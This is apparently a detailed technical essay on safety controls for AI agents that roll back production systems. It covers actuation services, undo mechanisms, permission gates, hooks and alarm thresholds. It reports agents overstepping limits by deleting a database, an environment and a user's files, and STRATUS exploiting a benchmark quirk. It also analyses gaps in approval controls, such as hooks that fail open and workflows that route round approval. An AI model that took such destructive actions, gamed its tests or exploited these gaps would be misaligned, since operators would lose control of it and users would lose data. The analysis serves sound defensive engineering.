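Google doesn't let AI Operator, its agent for live alerts, run commands on production systems directly. The agent sends its request to a separate service, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues call Actus or the Actuation Agent. Actus gives the agent a list of available tools, fills in the details of the request and turns it into a concrete plan. It then checks the plan, executes it and follows up on the result. This division makes sense because the checks stay the same however the language model reasons.

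One of the checks is a dry run, which Google requires every tool for agents to support. For the payout company, it would have listed 20 machines changing from version 42 to version 41. Someone who saw the list might have objected to the number of machines. But the dry run wouldn't have shown that the old version can't read the new balances, because it computes only the change, not its consequences. Railway's dry run also failed to prevent its outage.

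Actus also checks that the action relates to an open incident. This stops an agent from changing things at random, but a false alarm can also open an incident, so Patil's agent could have passed this check.

The capacity check is more powerful because it works even when the diagnosis is wrong. It verifies that the remaining machines can carry the load before software takes any out of service. Papapanagiotou and colleagues note that the same action may be safe at ordinary times and dangerous when a region is at peak load. In the cluster with work for 17 machines, a rule that no machine may be more than 90 per cent busy would require 19 machines in service (17 ÷ 0.9 = 18.9), so the rollback could restart only one machine at a time.

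A lock prevents two repairs from interfering with each other. Actus checks for other actions in progress, and Bindschaedler describes in detail how such a lock can work. Each plan names the services it will touch, and plans that touch the same service run one at a time. The software also checks the plan's assumptions again when it executes the plan. AWS's directory software lacked this second check in October 2025. Locks usually cover only repairs, but large scheduled jobs could use them too. If the payout job had held the lock on its cluster, the agent would have had to wait or ask.

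The rollback should then start with one small part of the system. If the payout company's agent had begun with one machine in 20, that machine would have failed to read about 39 per cent of balances, and the fault would have affected about 2 per cent of payments. Working in stages prolongs a real outage, but the first stage can be short because unreadable data causes errors within seconds.

After each stage, the agent has to wait and check the system's health. Google doesn't say how long AI Operator waits, and no single period suits every kind of damage. Failed reads appear within seconds and the effects of empty caches within minutes, but nobody may notice a missed payout until morning. The check should therefore cover more than the original alert, such as whether every job that was running before the rollback is still running or has finished.

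The check also needs to use the state of the live system rather than the deployment records. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (2026) describes a rollback program that crashes because another upgrade has changed the same list of active versions. The records then state that the rollback happened, while the new version is still running. An agent that trusts the records would wrongly attribute the system's later behavior to the old version.

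If the health check fails, the agent shouldn't keep trying indefinitely. Google uses circuit breakers, which cut an agent off when it acts too often. After the GitHub outage, Matsunobu gave stricter advice, never to repeat a failover, which suits repairs that use up capacity each time. The limit on attempts should apply to the service as well as to the alert. Otherwise, if the first rollback sets off a new alert, the agent could start counting again from zero.

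People also need a way to stop the agent. Google's "Red Button" lets engineers pause all agents' actions in progress, block new ones or withdraw every agent's permission to act without approval. Actus can also require approval for a single plan that looks risky. But pausing a rollback halfway leaves some machines on the old version and some on the new one, as in Ostrow's example. Switching automation off can also disable something useful, as it did at GitHub. Operators should decide in advance whether a stopped rollback stays where it is, continues to the end or goes back, and they should rehearse that procedure.

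The evidence that such controls work comes mostly from their builders. Google reports that AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but not how many harmful actions Actus stopped or let through. Bindschaedler tested a related design by injecting faults into a demonstration application. An agent built on GPT-4 caused harm in 27 of 30 incidents when it could run any command. It caused harm in none of 30 when it could choose only from seven defined actions and a trusted program checked each choice first. With so few incidents, the true rate could still be as high as 12 per cent. He also counted harm only if response times or errors worsened by more than 10 per cent for over 30 seconds, so a half-finished payout would not have counted.

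### STRATUS: undoing a repair that fails

Even a careful repair can be wrong, so an agent needs a way to undo it. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of AI agents that repairs cloud software without human help and undoes its own failed repairs. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. A mitigation agent makes changes, an undo agent reverses them, and a lock stops the two from working at the same time.

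The mitigation agent works in transactions, a term from databases for a group of changes that either all take effect or all disappear. It records the current state, runs up to 20 commands and compares the severity of the problem before and after. Severity is a weighted sum:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violated service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

A complete crash counts as infinitely severe. If severity is no higher than before the transaction, the agent keeps its changes. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state. As long as the undo works perfectly, severity is therefore never higher after a transaction than before it. Chen and colleagues call this property transactional non-regression.

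Each time the mitigation agent changes something, STRATUS adds the previous state of that object to a list called a stack. To undo the changes, the undo agent restores these states from newest to oldest, without using a language model to decide what to do. STRATUS rejects actions that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it moves a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

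In *Remediation*, Vanlightly gives a good reason to keep the undo this simple. Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, tried to create a folder and didn't detect that the command had failed. It then moved a user's files, one by one, into the folder that didn't exist, and the files were lost. When the user asked it to reverse this, it repeated the mistake by looking for the files in the missing folder, so the repair failed too. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may have to rely on backups, records of changes and other controls outside the agent.

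Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a collection of simulated cloud failures. Using GPT-4o, it solved nine when it could undo a failed attempt and try again, three when it could retry without undoing, and two when it had only one attempt. But retries take time. With up to nine allowed, STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes per problem, longer than the ten minutes that Treynor and colleagues' example leaves for a repair.

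On a second collection, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but Chen and colleagues found that in eight problems it exploited a quirk in the test that made the fault disappear when the affected program restarted. They concede that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as a wrong configuration. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, notes that evidence for safety measures like this one comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

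The guarantee also applies only to the end of each transaction. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30 during a bad repair before the undo returns it to 15. The other agents see only the 15, but users experience the higher severity too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet undo everything, particularly changes to data inside applications and effects on the outside world.

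Both limits matter in the payout illustration. If every weight is 1, severity starts at 1 because of the anomaly alert. The rollback kills the job and the alert clears. If STRATUS measures severity before merchants run into errors, severity is 0 and STRATUS keeps the rollback. If it measures later, it may well restore version 42, but the job will still be half finished and the overwritten balances will still be wrong.

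### GuardedAct: predicting the damage first

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, a system that tries to predict the damage an action would cause before it runs. A language model proposes five types of repair: restart a service, move traffic away from it, shift traffic elsewhere, limit the number of requests, or roll back a configuration. A simplified copy of the backend replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies each proposal and simulates the next 60 seconds. GuardedAct then estimates the blast radius, B, by adding up how long each nearby service would be in trouble, with more weight for busier services.

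Cai and colleagues injected five types of fault into a demonstration social network, 100 times each: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a wrong setting and an unstable network connection. When the model carried out its proposals directly, it damaged 25.6 per cent of the services that the fault had not affected. With GuardedAct, it damaged 5.2 per cent, and the share of trials that ended in recovery within five minutes rose from 64 to 87.4 per cent. GuardedAct sent 35 per cent of actions to humans.

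Just over half of the reduction in damage came simply from restricting the model to the five types of action, which lowered the damage to 14.2 per cent without simulation or human review.

The recovery times are harder to believe. GuardedAct averaged 61.4 seconds, against 59.6 for direct execution. Cai and colleagues attribute the extra time to the simulation and don't mention any wait for humans. If an engineer took five minutes to respond in 35 per cent of cases, that alone would add about 105 seconds to the average. The results for the gate also seem inconsistent. With a very permissive gate, which sent only 5 per cent of actions to humans, recovery was 94 per cent. Removing the gate altogether should change little more, yet Cai and colleagues report that it cut recovery by 14 to 20 points compared with the full system, and they don't explain why.

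For rollbacks, the bigger problem is the gate itself. It decides whether an action may run without approval by calculating a rollback confidence, RC:

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the same incident. The reversibility score r runs from 0 to 1 and depends only on the type of action. Cai and colleagues set its values using 30 hand-labelled recovery records. The action runs if RC is at least 0.6, the default threshold, and otherwise goes to a human for review.

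B can't exceed Bmax, so B / Bmax is at most 1 and RC is at least r. Configuration rollback has an r of 0.90, so even the most damaging rollback on the list scores 0.90 and runs without approval. The table gives the result for every type of action at the default gate.

| Action | r | Lowest possible RC | Runs without approval if B is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | 0.90 | any size |
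| Limiting requests | 0.45 | 0.45 | 73% of Bmax |
| Shifting traffic | 0.30 | 0.30 | 57% of Bmax |
| Moving traffic away | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% of Bmax |
| Restart | 0.10 | 0.10 | 44% of Bmax |

Adjusting the gate doesn't solve this. Cai and colleagues recommend settings between 0.55 and 0.70, all of which let every configuration rollback through. At 0.90, humans would have to review 80 per cent of actions and recovery would fall to 65 per cent, but the worst rollback would still pass.

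Because the gate compares actions only with each other, it can also approve a dangerous action when the alternatives are worse. Suppose a restart has a blast radius of 2. If it is the only proposal, its RC is 0.10 and a human reviews it. If the model adds another proposal with a blast radius of 5, the restart's RC rises to 0.64 and the gate approves it, even though the restart is no safer.

The high r is understandable given the tests. One of the five faults was a wrong setting, and restoring the previous value is easy to reverse. But some settings determine the format in which a program writes its data, and rolling one of those back can cause the same trouble as returning to version 41. None of the five tests involved a healthy system with an unusual load, so an operator can't infer from the 5.2 per cent how GuardedAct would handle a false alarm.

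The gate would be much more useful for rollbacks if r were set for each release, so that a change of colour might get 0.9 and a change of data format 0.1. It also needs a fixed upper limit on B, above which a human decides, however reversible the action appears. Both changes still depend on a realistic estimate of the damage, but GuardedAct's simulation replays measurements such as response times and error rates. It contains no customer balances, so it cannot show whether an old version would misread them.

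## Setting permissions, and what they cannot decide

An operations agent can only do damage that its permissions allow, so operators usually try to make it safe by limiting those permissions. They decide which identity the agent uses, which resources it can reach, which types of action it can take, and under what conditions each action is available. The guiding principle is least privilege, giving a program only the access its job requires. This is hard to apply to a rollback agent because its job requires access to the action that can cause the outage.

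### An identity for the agent

Papapanagiotou and colleagues rule out letting agents at Google use an engineer's login, though that is the easiest way to connect an agent to production. They warn that a single bad prompt could bring down the company's systems worldwide, because an engineer's standing credentials work at any hour and usually cover far more than one repair. Google instead gives agents their own identities and grants them permissions only when a task needs them. Separate identities let Google reserve some actions for people and trace every automatic change to the agent that made it.

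Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's operations agent for its Azure cloud, follows much of this. According to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, creating an agent also creates a managed identity, a software account with no password for staff to manage. The identity has no access to the customer's resources until someone assigns them to it. That person chooses either Reader access, which lets the agent view resources and logs, or Privileged access, which also lets it change the resources.

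At both permission levels, even Reader, an agent can close alerts and change monitoring settings across a whole subscription, the unit that contains a customer's resources. A mistake in doing so could hide a fault from the on-call engineer, though it wouldn't break a service directly.

If the agent's identity lacks a permission, the agent can ask to use an administrator's. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* describes how the agent tries the command under its own identity, gets an error and shows a button labelled "Grant permissions". If an administrator clicks it, the agent runs the command again with that person's credentials, and the result includes the administrator's name. In a long investigation, the agent can reuse the credentials for every operation in the task, but not in other tasks.

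This gives the agent access on demand, but through a human's credentials, which Google's rule is meant to avoid. During a long investigation, the agent could in principle change almost anything the administrator can. Kiro was also using its operator's permissions when it reportedly deleted an environment. It would be safer to give the agent's own identity the one missing permission for a few minutes.

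### What the agent can reach

Azure customers put related resources, such as a service's machines and database, into resource groups. A role, or named set of permissions, can apply to a single resource, a group or a whole subscription. An agent with the Contributor role on a resource group can manage everything in it. At the payout company, this would include the database, even if the agent only needs to change the software version. A custom role lists specific actions, so the company could let the agent update the software and nothing else.

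Microsoft recommends giving an agent access to a single resource at first, to resource groups in production, and to a whole subscription only for development and testing. But narrow permissions don't fully contain the damage an agent can do, because restarting a service inside the resource group can disrupt services outside it.

The agent may also be able to use other software to do things its own permissions don't allow. For example, Azure SRE Agent can start a GitHub Actions workflow, an automated procedure that many companies use to deploy software. These workflows typically have their own credentials, so if a workflow can roll back production, the agent can too, however narrow its own role. Microsoft notes that the agent's approval buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so a rollback through a workflow may go ahead without approval unless the company adds a separate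 control.

### Which actions it can take

An operator can let an agent write its own commands or give it a fixed list of typed actions. A typed action has a name and defined inputs. For example, "roll back" takes a service and a version, each chosen from an approved list. The agent fills in the inputs, and an ordinary program carries out the steps. Studies by Bindschaedler and by Cai and colleagues both found that typed actions greatly reduced the damage done by the agents they tested.

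One reason is that the model has fewer steps to get wrong. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which agents had to change the type of a virtual machine, which meant saving a copy, destroying the machine and creating a new one. Agents that had to perform each step themselves failed while saving the copy. An agent that only had to edit one setting did better, because a tool called Terraform worked out the steps. The test covered a single task and used models from the GPT-4 generation, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents fail.

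Microsoft instead gives its agent Azure's whole command-line tool and filters the commands. Read commands run immediately. Write commands, such as those that restart, update or resize a resource, need approval in Review mode and run immediately in Autonomous mode. The software blocks all delete commands and all commands for Key Vault, where customers keep passwords and certificates. It also blocks changes to any resource that the customer has locked as read-only. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes similar categories of read, write and delete. Administrators set each tool to always allow, always ask or always deny.

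A ban on deletion would help against an agent like the one at PocketOS, but it does little about rollbacks, which count as writes. A filter enforcing the ban treats returning a cluster to version 41 in the middle of a payout the same as changing a button's colour. It also wouldn't catch the overwritten balances, because version 41 overwrites them later, while handling ordinary sales.

Customers can add rules that allow particular commands, deny them, or make the agent ask first. Microsoft documents how these rules combine with the two modes, and some of the combinations are surprising. The table shows what happens when the agent attempts a rollback through Azure.

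| Agent's role | Mode | Rule for rollbacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Either | None | An administrator has to lend credentials |
| Contributor | Review | None | The agent waits for approval |
| Contributor | Review | Allow | The rollback runs immediately |
| Contributor | Autonomous | None | The rollback runs immediately |
| Contributor | Autonomous | Ask | The rollback runs immediately |
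| Contributor | Either | Deny | The software blocks it, unless an administrator's script overrides the rule |

In Autonomous mode, an Ask rule doesn't make the agent ask for approval. An Allow rule skips approval even in Review mode, and any user can add one for a single conversation, although only administrators can approve an action. One of Microsoft's sample configurations allows every command that begins with "kubectl rollout". That includes "kubectl rollout undo", the rollback command in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters. A company that copied the sample would let its agent roll back without approval.

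The default mode has changed too. During the preview, Microsoft wrote that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. In March 2026, new incident response plans, which define how the agent handles alerts, still defaulted to Review. By June they defaulted to Autonomous, though Microsoft still recommended Review for production incidents. Customers who have given the agent write access and want to approve its rollbacks therefore have to change this setting.

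### Separating observation from execution

Least privilege can also apply to the parts of an agent. *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that investigates with one component and makes changes with another. The Observer plans the work and forms hypotheses, but it can't run commands and reads only summaries of the evidence, written by the Compressor. The Probe runs read-only commands. Only the Executor can change the system, and each of its commands has to match one of 47 permitted patterns.

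Yang and colleagues tested AOI on 86 problems from AIOpsLab, the collection of simulated failures that Chen and colleagues used for STRATUS. Thirteen of the problems required a repair, and the rest required only detection or diagnosis.

| Model | System | All problems solved | Repair problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | STRATUS | 43.0% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AOI | 58.1% | 53.8% |
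| Qwen3-14B, average of five runs | STRATUS | 22.1% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, average of five runs | AOI | 38.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Simple agent without the separation | 57.0% | 76.9% |

The headline results are higher, at 66.3 per cent for AOI and 41.9 per cent for STRATUS, both with Qwen3-14B, but they count a problem as solved if any of five separate runs succeeded. An agent in production can't try five times from a fresh start, so the averages are more informative.

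Yang and colleagues credit the separation with preventing repairs before the diagnosis is complete. This is plausible, but they didn't test AOI without the separation, and AOI also differs from STRATUS in how it manages memory. They also didn't count the damage from wrong repairs. The model seems to matter more for repairs, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved ten of the 13 repair problems with a simple agent, while AOI solved seven with GPT-4o-mini. The results suggest that an operator can separate the roles without losing performance, but they don't show how much safety this adds.

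In one of AOI's successful repairs, several databases couldn't start because a storage definition was missing. The Observer worked this out and told the Executor to recreate the definition, delete the databases' pending requests for storage and restart every service. All 12 components recovered, and the task took 19 minutes. Deleting the requests was harmless because they had never received any storage. If the Observer had misread the evidence, a similar instruction could have removed storage that held live data.

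The Observer also decides when there is enough evidence to act, and it sometimes reports faults in healthy systems. Three of the 86 problems contain no fault. In five runs of each with Qwen3-14B, AOI wrongly reported a fault in five of the 15 runs. These problems asked only whether there was a fault, so no repair followed. Qwen3-14B is a small model, and stronger ones may do better. But in production, an Observer that reaches the wrong conclusion can pass the wrong instruction to the Executor, which can carry it out if the command matches a permitted pattern.

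Microsoft says it also runs the agent's reasoning and execution in separate computing environments so that a security breach in one doesn't spread to others. This protects against attackers but doesn't improve the agent's decisions.

### The same rollback at different times

Suppose the payout company has fixed its data problem, so versions 41 and 42 can both read all the balances. The agent has permission to roll back the 20-machine cluster, and it restarts four machines at a time.

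At five in the morning, the 20-machine cluster is 30 per cent busy, which is enough work for six machines. During the rollback, the remaining 16 are each 37.5 per cent busy, so customers notice nothing. At the midday peak, there is enough work for 17 machines, so the remaining 16 can't keep up and payments fail. At 02:47 on the night of the monthly payout, the load is just as high, and the rollback also kills the payout job.

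The identity, role, target and command are the same each time, so a permission that depends only on these can't allow the rollback at five and refuse it at 02:47.

Permissions work best against actions that an agent never needs. The PocketOS agent had no reason to delete a production database, so a narrower key would have prevented the loss without making the agent less useful. But a rollback agent needs permission to roll back, so permissions can limit how many services it can affect but not how often it is wrong. If one in 50 of its rollbacks is a mistake, limiting it to one service instead of ten makes each mistake smaller, but one in 50 will still be a mistake.

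An agent or engineer using judgement can tell the three cases apart. If they check the load and the job schedule, they will probably see that 02:47 is a bad time. However, nothing guarantees that they will check, not even written instructions, as Crane concluded after the PocketOS incident. After a year in production, Microsoft concluded that "restriction is only half the answer", because the authority that makes an agent useful also makes it risky. Microsoft sells such an agent and has an interest in customers giving the agent more authority, but the payout example supports the point.

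Operators should therefore set permissions on the assumption that the agent's judgement will sometimes fail. They can ask how much damage a wrong rollback would do at the worst possible time, and whether they could accept it. The payout company couldn't accept that damage on payout night, so a permission that applies at all hours is too broad.

### Conditions on the state of the system

Instead of granting a permission at all hours, an operator can make an action available only when the system is in a suitable state. The payout company might let the agent roll back alone only if all of these conditions hold:

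- The machines left in service would be at most 90 per cent busy.
- No job on the schedule is running on the cluster.
- The earlier version is on the list of versions that are safe to return to.
- Someone deployed a new version within the past hour.

The first condition determines how many machines the agent can restart at once. If N is the number of machines and W is the number that the current work would fully occupy, the largest number it can restart, k, is:

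k = N − W / 0.9, rounded down

At five in the morning, this gives 20 − 6 / 0.9 = 13.3, so the agent could restart up to 13 machines at a time. At midday, it could restart only one. If the cluster is more than 85.5 per cent busy, k is zero and the agent has to ask. At 02:47, the first condition would still allow one restart at a time, but the second would stop the agent because of the payout job.

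In this way, the company turns part of an engineer's judgement into a rule. Someone realises in advance that rolling back during a payout is dangerous, and software enforces the rule even if the agent overlooks the payout.

On Azure, such a rule would go in a hook, a script that runs before each command and can allow it, block it or ask for approval. Unlike an Ask rule, a hook can make the agent wait for approval even in Autonomous mode. Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* gives an example that checks commands against a list of dangerous wording, and warns that such a list is "not a security boundary" because a different spelling can get past it. A hook for the payout company would have to recognise every command that can cause a rollback. It would also have to look up the load and the schedule, because Azure sends it details of the command but not the state of the system.

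The default settings are risky. If the script crashes or takes too long, Azure lets the command go ahead unless the customer has chosen otherwise. During an outage, when the company most needs the check, the script may well fail because it can't reach the monitoring system or the schedule, and the command would then run unchecked. A hook on the main agent also doesn't apply to the additional agents it starts. And if the customer uses a language model instead of a script to make the check, Azure treats a response that calls for human approval as permission to proceed.

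Google's actuation service assesses the risk of every request. Papapanagiotou and colleagues list ongoing deployments, active incidents and the time of day among the factors it considers. If the risk is high or production looks anomalous, the service reduces the agent's autonomy from L3 to L2, and a human has to approve the action. This would probably have stopped Patil's agent, because the anomaly score that prompted the rollback would also have been a reason to require approval.

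But most real faults make production look anomalous too. If the agent had to request approval for every anomaly, it could rarely act alone when it was needed. Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain which anomalies Google's agent must ask about.

Conditions also fail when the system is in a state nobody foresaw. Suppose an engineer at the payout company is copying balances to a new database by hand. The cluster is 50 per cent busy, the schedule is empty, the earlier version is safe and someone deployed a new one 20 minutes ago. The copying slows the database and sets off an alert. All four conditions hold, so the agent rolls back the deployment, and the restarts interrupt the copying halfway through. The company could have added a condition about copying data if somebody had thought of it. GitHub's engineers could likewise have blocked automatic failovers during migrations, but they learned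 of the danger only from the outage.

It helps to list the states in which the agent may act and to send everything else to a person. The condition about recent deployments is an example. Patil doesn't mention a recent deployment, so the condition might have stopped her agent even if nobody had thought about batch jobs. Listing permitted states is safer than trying to list every dangerous one, but the agent has to ask for approval more often. It also can't catch an unforeseen state that looks normal in every measurement the rule uses, as in the copying example.

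### What narrow permissions cost

Every restriction also rules out some useful repairs. For example, connections to a website start to fail if nobody renews the certificate that proves its identity before it expires. Azure SRE Agent might find the cause within a minute, but it couldn't renew a certificate in Key Vault because Microsoft blocks those commands. GuardedAct's model couldn't propose a suitable repair either, because none of its five types of repair replaces a certificate.

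In a new kind of incident, an agent with narrow permissions can still investigate and suggest a repair, but the outage continues until someone else carries it out. On Azure, only an administrator can lend the agent credentials, so the delay could be longer if the on-call engineer isn't one. The longer outage is often worth accepting, because operators have the least evidence about the agent's judgement in new kinds of incidents.

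After such a delay, a company may be tempted to grant the missing permission permanently. After a few more incidents, the agent could have nearly as much access as the engineers. Temporary permissions prevent this, but someone has to grant them during an outage and may not read the request carefully.

Operators can grant read access more freely, because restricting it may make wrong rollbacks more likely. The agent should usually be able to read the job schedule, the deployment history and any record of migrations in progress, but not passwords or customers' personal data.

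## Choosing the thresholds that start an automatic response

The threshold determines how often an agent acts within its permissions. If the operator sets it too low, the agent rolls back healthy systems, and if it is too high, real outages last longer. Patil doesn't explain why her agent's threshold was 0.75, and nobody can judge such a number without knowing how the detector calculates its score.

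### From a measurement to a score

Take a simple detector that checks how busy the payment cluster is at three in the morning. Over the past few weeks the median was 30 per cent, and on half of the nights the reading was within 4 points of that. The detector uses these 4 points as its unit and calculates how far tonight's reading is from the median:

d = |reading − median| / 4

Tonight the cluster is 85 per cent busy, so d is 55 / 4 = 13.75. A second formula converts d to a scale from 0 to 1:

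score = d / (d + 2)

This gives a score of 0.87. A night when the cluster is 34 per cent busy would score only 0.33, and the score reaches the 0.75 threshold at 54 per cent.

The developer chose the 2 in the second formula. If it were 5, the same night would score 0.73 instead of 0.87, and no response would start. The chance of a fault is the same either way, so a score of 0.87 can't mean an 87 per cent chance of a fault.

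Commercial detectors are more elaborate but have the same limitation. Elastic's *Anomaly score explanation* describes a scale from 0 to 100 on which the highest scores go to the biggest anomalies the detector has seen so far. The detector estimates how improbable the current reading is, considers the 11 preceding intervals and, by default, scores long anomalies higher than short ones. When a bigger anomaly arrives, the detector lowers the scores of earlier ones. A night that scored 87 in March might therefore score 60 in April without any new information about that night.

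Some detectors do calculate a kind of probability. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) describes a method that compares a detector's latest errors with a rolling window of earlier ones and uses the bell curve to turn the difference into a likelihood. On this scale, 0.87 means that about 13 per cent of normal readings would be at least as extreme. A month has 8,640 five-minute windows, so a healthy system would score 0.87 or higher about 1,120 times.

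The operator needs to know how likely a fault is, given the reading. This can be very different from the probability of such a reading if the system is healthy. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Anomaly Detection in Real-World Cloud Telemetry* (Dhyani and Mukherjea, 2026) sets the threshold for its likelihood scores at 0.9973, so a score of 0.87 would not have raised an alarm.

### Checking scores against past incidents

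To learn what a score means in practice, an operator has to compare past scores with what was wrong at the time. Elastic's *Troubleshooting machine learning anomaly detection and frequently asked questions* explains that a detector is meant to rank periods by how anomalous they are, and recommends tracking real incidents to see how well they match the rankings.

Suppose that last year the payment company had 60 alarms with scores between 0.8 and 0.9, and engineers found a real fault behind six of them. A score of 0.87 would then mean about a 10 per cent chance of a fault. With only six faults, the true figure could easily be 5 or 20 per cent. The estimate also applies only while the system resembles last year's, so it is least reliable for a job that has never run before. The company should also review its outages, because faults that scored below the threshold raised no alarm.

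A simpler check is to compare the detector's actual false-alarm rate with the rate the operator set. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) defines the gap between the two as calibration error. If the payment company sets a rate of 0.1 per cent and gets 0.5, it will have about 43 false alarms a month instead of nine.

Many operators avoid these questions by choosing a percentile, such as an alarm for the most unusual 5 per cent of readings. This fixes the number of alarms regardless of how many faults occur. *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói* (2026) describes a 95th-percentile threshold as an "inspection budget", which came to about 57 alerts a day in that study. That may suit a person who reviews a list. But an agent that takes a reading every five minutes and acts on each alarm would respond 432 times in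 a 30-day month even if nothing ever broke.

The bus study also found that a single threshold for all bus lines works badly. Some lines always had high scores, so they accounted for most of the alerts. On the worst day in the data, the common threshold flagged only 5.7 per cent of trips, but it flagged 29.3 per cent when each line's scores were measured against that line's own history. An operations agent similarly needs a separate baseline for each service, because a load that is alarming for a login service may be routine for a reporting system.

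### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can raise mostly false alarms if faults are rare enough. Suppose a service has four real faults a month, each lasting one five-minute window. The detector catches 95 per cent of them and raises a false alarm in 0.5 per cent of healthy windows.

- True alarms: 4 × 0.95 = 3.8
- False alarms: 8,636 × 0.005 = 43.2
- Share of alarms that are real: 3.8 / (3.8 + 43.2) = 8 per cent

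An agent that rolled back after every alarm would be responding to nothing about eleven times out of twelve.

People tend to overlook this because they focus on the 95 per cent and forget how many healthy windows there are. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made the same argument about software that detects hackers, and showed that the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Here, perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 8 to 8.5 per cent, while reducing false alarms could raise it much further.

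| False-alarm rate | False alarms a month | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 43.2 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 8.6 | 31% |
| 0.05% | 4.3 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 81% |

Real detectors perform about as badly. Dhyani and Mukherjea tested six versions of a detector on telemetry from IBM's cloud, recorded every five minutes. The version with the fewest false alarms raised 66 in about three months and caught five of 18 incidents, so 7 per cent of its alarms were real. The others caught four to six incidents and raised 110 to 163 false alarms. Some of the false alarms may have been small faults that nobody recorded, but that is a weak reason to let an agent act on them. The example's 95 per cent detection rate is also optimistic, since the best of these detectors caught only a third of the incidents.

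Operators shouldn't choose a threshold by its benchmark score alone. Dhyani and Mukherjea used a benchmark that rewards early detection. One setting nearly doubled the score, from 21 to 41, but raised the number of falsely flagged readings from 66 to 3,318, and they rejected it as impractical.

### Requiring more than one alarm

A common remedy is a persistence requirement, which makes the agent wait until several readings in a row are abnormal. If false alarms are independent of one another, the chance of two in a row is 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000, so requiring two abnormal readings cuts false alarms from 43 a month to about 0.2. If real faults last at least two windows and the detector has an independent chance of detecting them in each window, it still catches about 3.6 of the four. The share of alarms that are real rises from 8 to 94 per cent.

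That calculation assumes that the windows are independent, meaning a false alarm in one doesn't make another more likely in the next. This may be true of random noise, but a two-hour batch job keeps the load high for 24 windows and can raise 24 alarms in a row every time it runs. If the windows were independent, such a streak would almost never happen. The job's alarms pass the filter after ten minutes, and the agent then seems to have much stronger evidence of a fault.

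One unfamiliar job a month lowers the share of alarms that are real from 94 to about 75 per cent, counting each job as a single alarm. Four jobs a month lower it to 46 per cent. Requiring several measurements to agree can still produce false alarms, because a large job can raise processor load, database traffic and response times together.

The agent could ignore a two-hour job if it waited for 25 abnormal windows before acting, but that would delay every genuine repair by more than two hours. Even waiting for a second window adds five minutes, half of the ten that Treynor and colleagues' example allows for a remediation.

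Dhyani and Mukherjea's results suggest that false alarms in real systems often come in runs. Their filter raised an alarm only after several abnormal readings within a set number of recent ones, then paused before it could raise another. By itself, the filter cut falsely flagged readings from 250 to 47. If those 250 had occurred at random, a rule requiring two in a row would have left two or three. The filter also cut correctly flagged readings from ten to two, so the share of flagged readings that were correct stayed at about 4 per cent.

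Waiting to act until a reading has stayed past the threshold for a set time still helps against short disturbances. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that in an intensive care unit, a 14-second delay cut false alarms by half and a 19-second delay cut them by two thirds. Operators should choose the delay and the threshold together, as *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) recommends, because a longer delay may make a lower threshold acceptable.

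Google's *Alerting on SLOs* argues that fixed delays also ignore how bad the problem is. A rule that waits for an hour of errors takes an hour to detect an outage, whether it is total or minor. The rule may never detect a service that fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, because each recovery restarts the wait.

### Responding to harm instead of unusual load

The batch job in Patil's scenario was unusual, but she doesn't mention any failed requests before the rollback. An agent could avoid this mistake by acting on signs that users are having trouble, such as failed payments, instead of on internal measurements such as processor load.

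Google's method begins with a service level objective (SLO), a target such as 99.9 per cent successful requests over 30 days. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the error budget, the share of requests that may fail. The burn rate measures how fast the service is using up that budget:

burn rate = current error rate / allowed error rate

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days, or 720 hours. At a burn rate of 14.4, 1.44 per cent of requests fail and the budget lasts 50 hours. One hour at this rate uses 14.4 / 720 = 2 per cent of the budget, and Google recommends waking an engineer at that point. It also recommends doing so after six hours at a burn rate of 6, which uses 5 per cent.

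This rule responds faster to worse problems, unlike a fixed delay. If a service with steady traffic had no errors before the fault, the one-hour average reaches 1.44 per cent after the following times.

| Requests failing | Burn rate | Time until the rule responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | Never |
| 1.44% | 14.4 | 1 hour |
| 10% | 100 | 8.6 minutes |
| 100% | 1,000 | 52 seconds |

In every case where it responds, the service has used 2 per cent of its budget.

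Google also requires the burn rate over the last five minutes to exceed 14.4. This second condition is especially important for an agent. If a service fails completely for five minutes and the agent repairs it, the one-hour average will stay above the threshold for most of the next hour, so an agent that relied on that average alone might roll back a service it had just fixed. The five-minute average falls below the threshold within five minutes of the repair.

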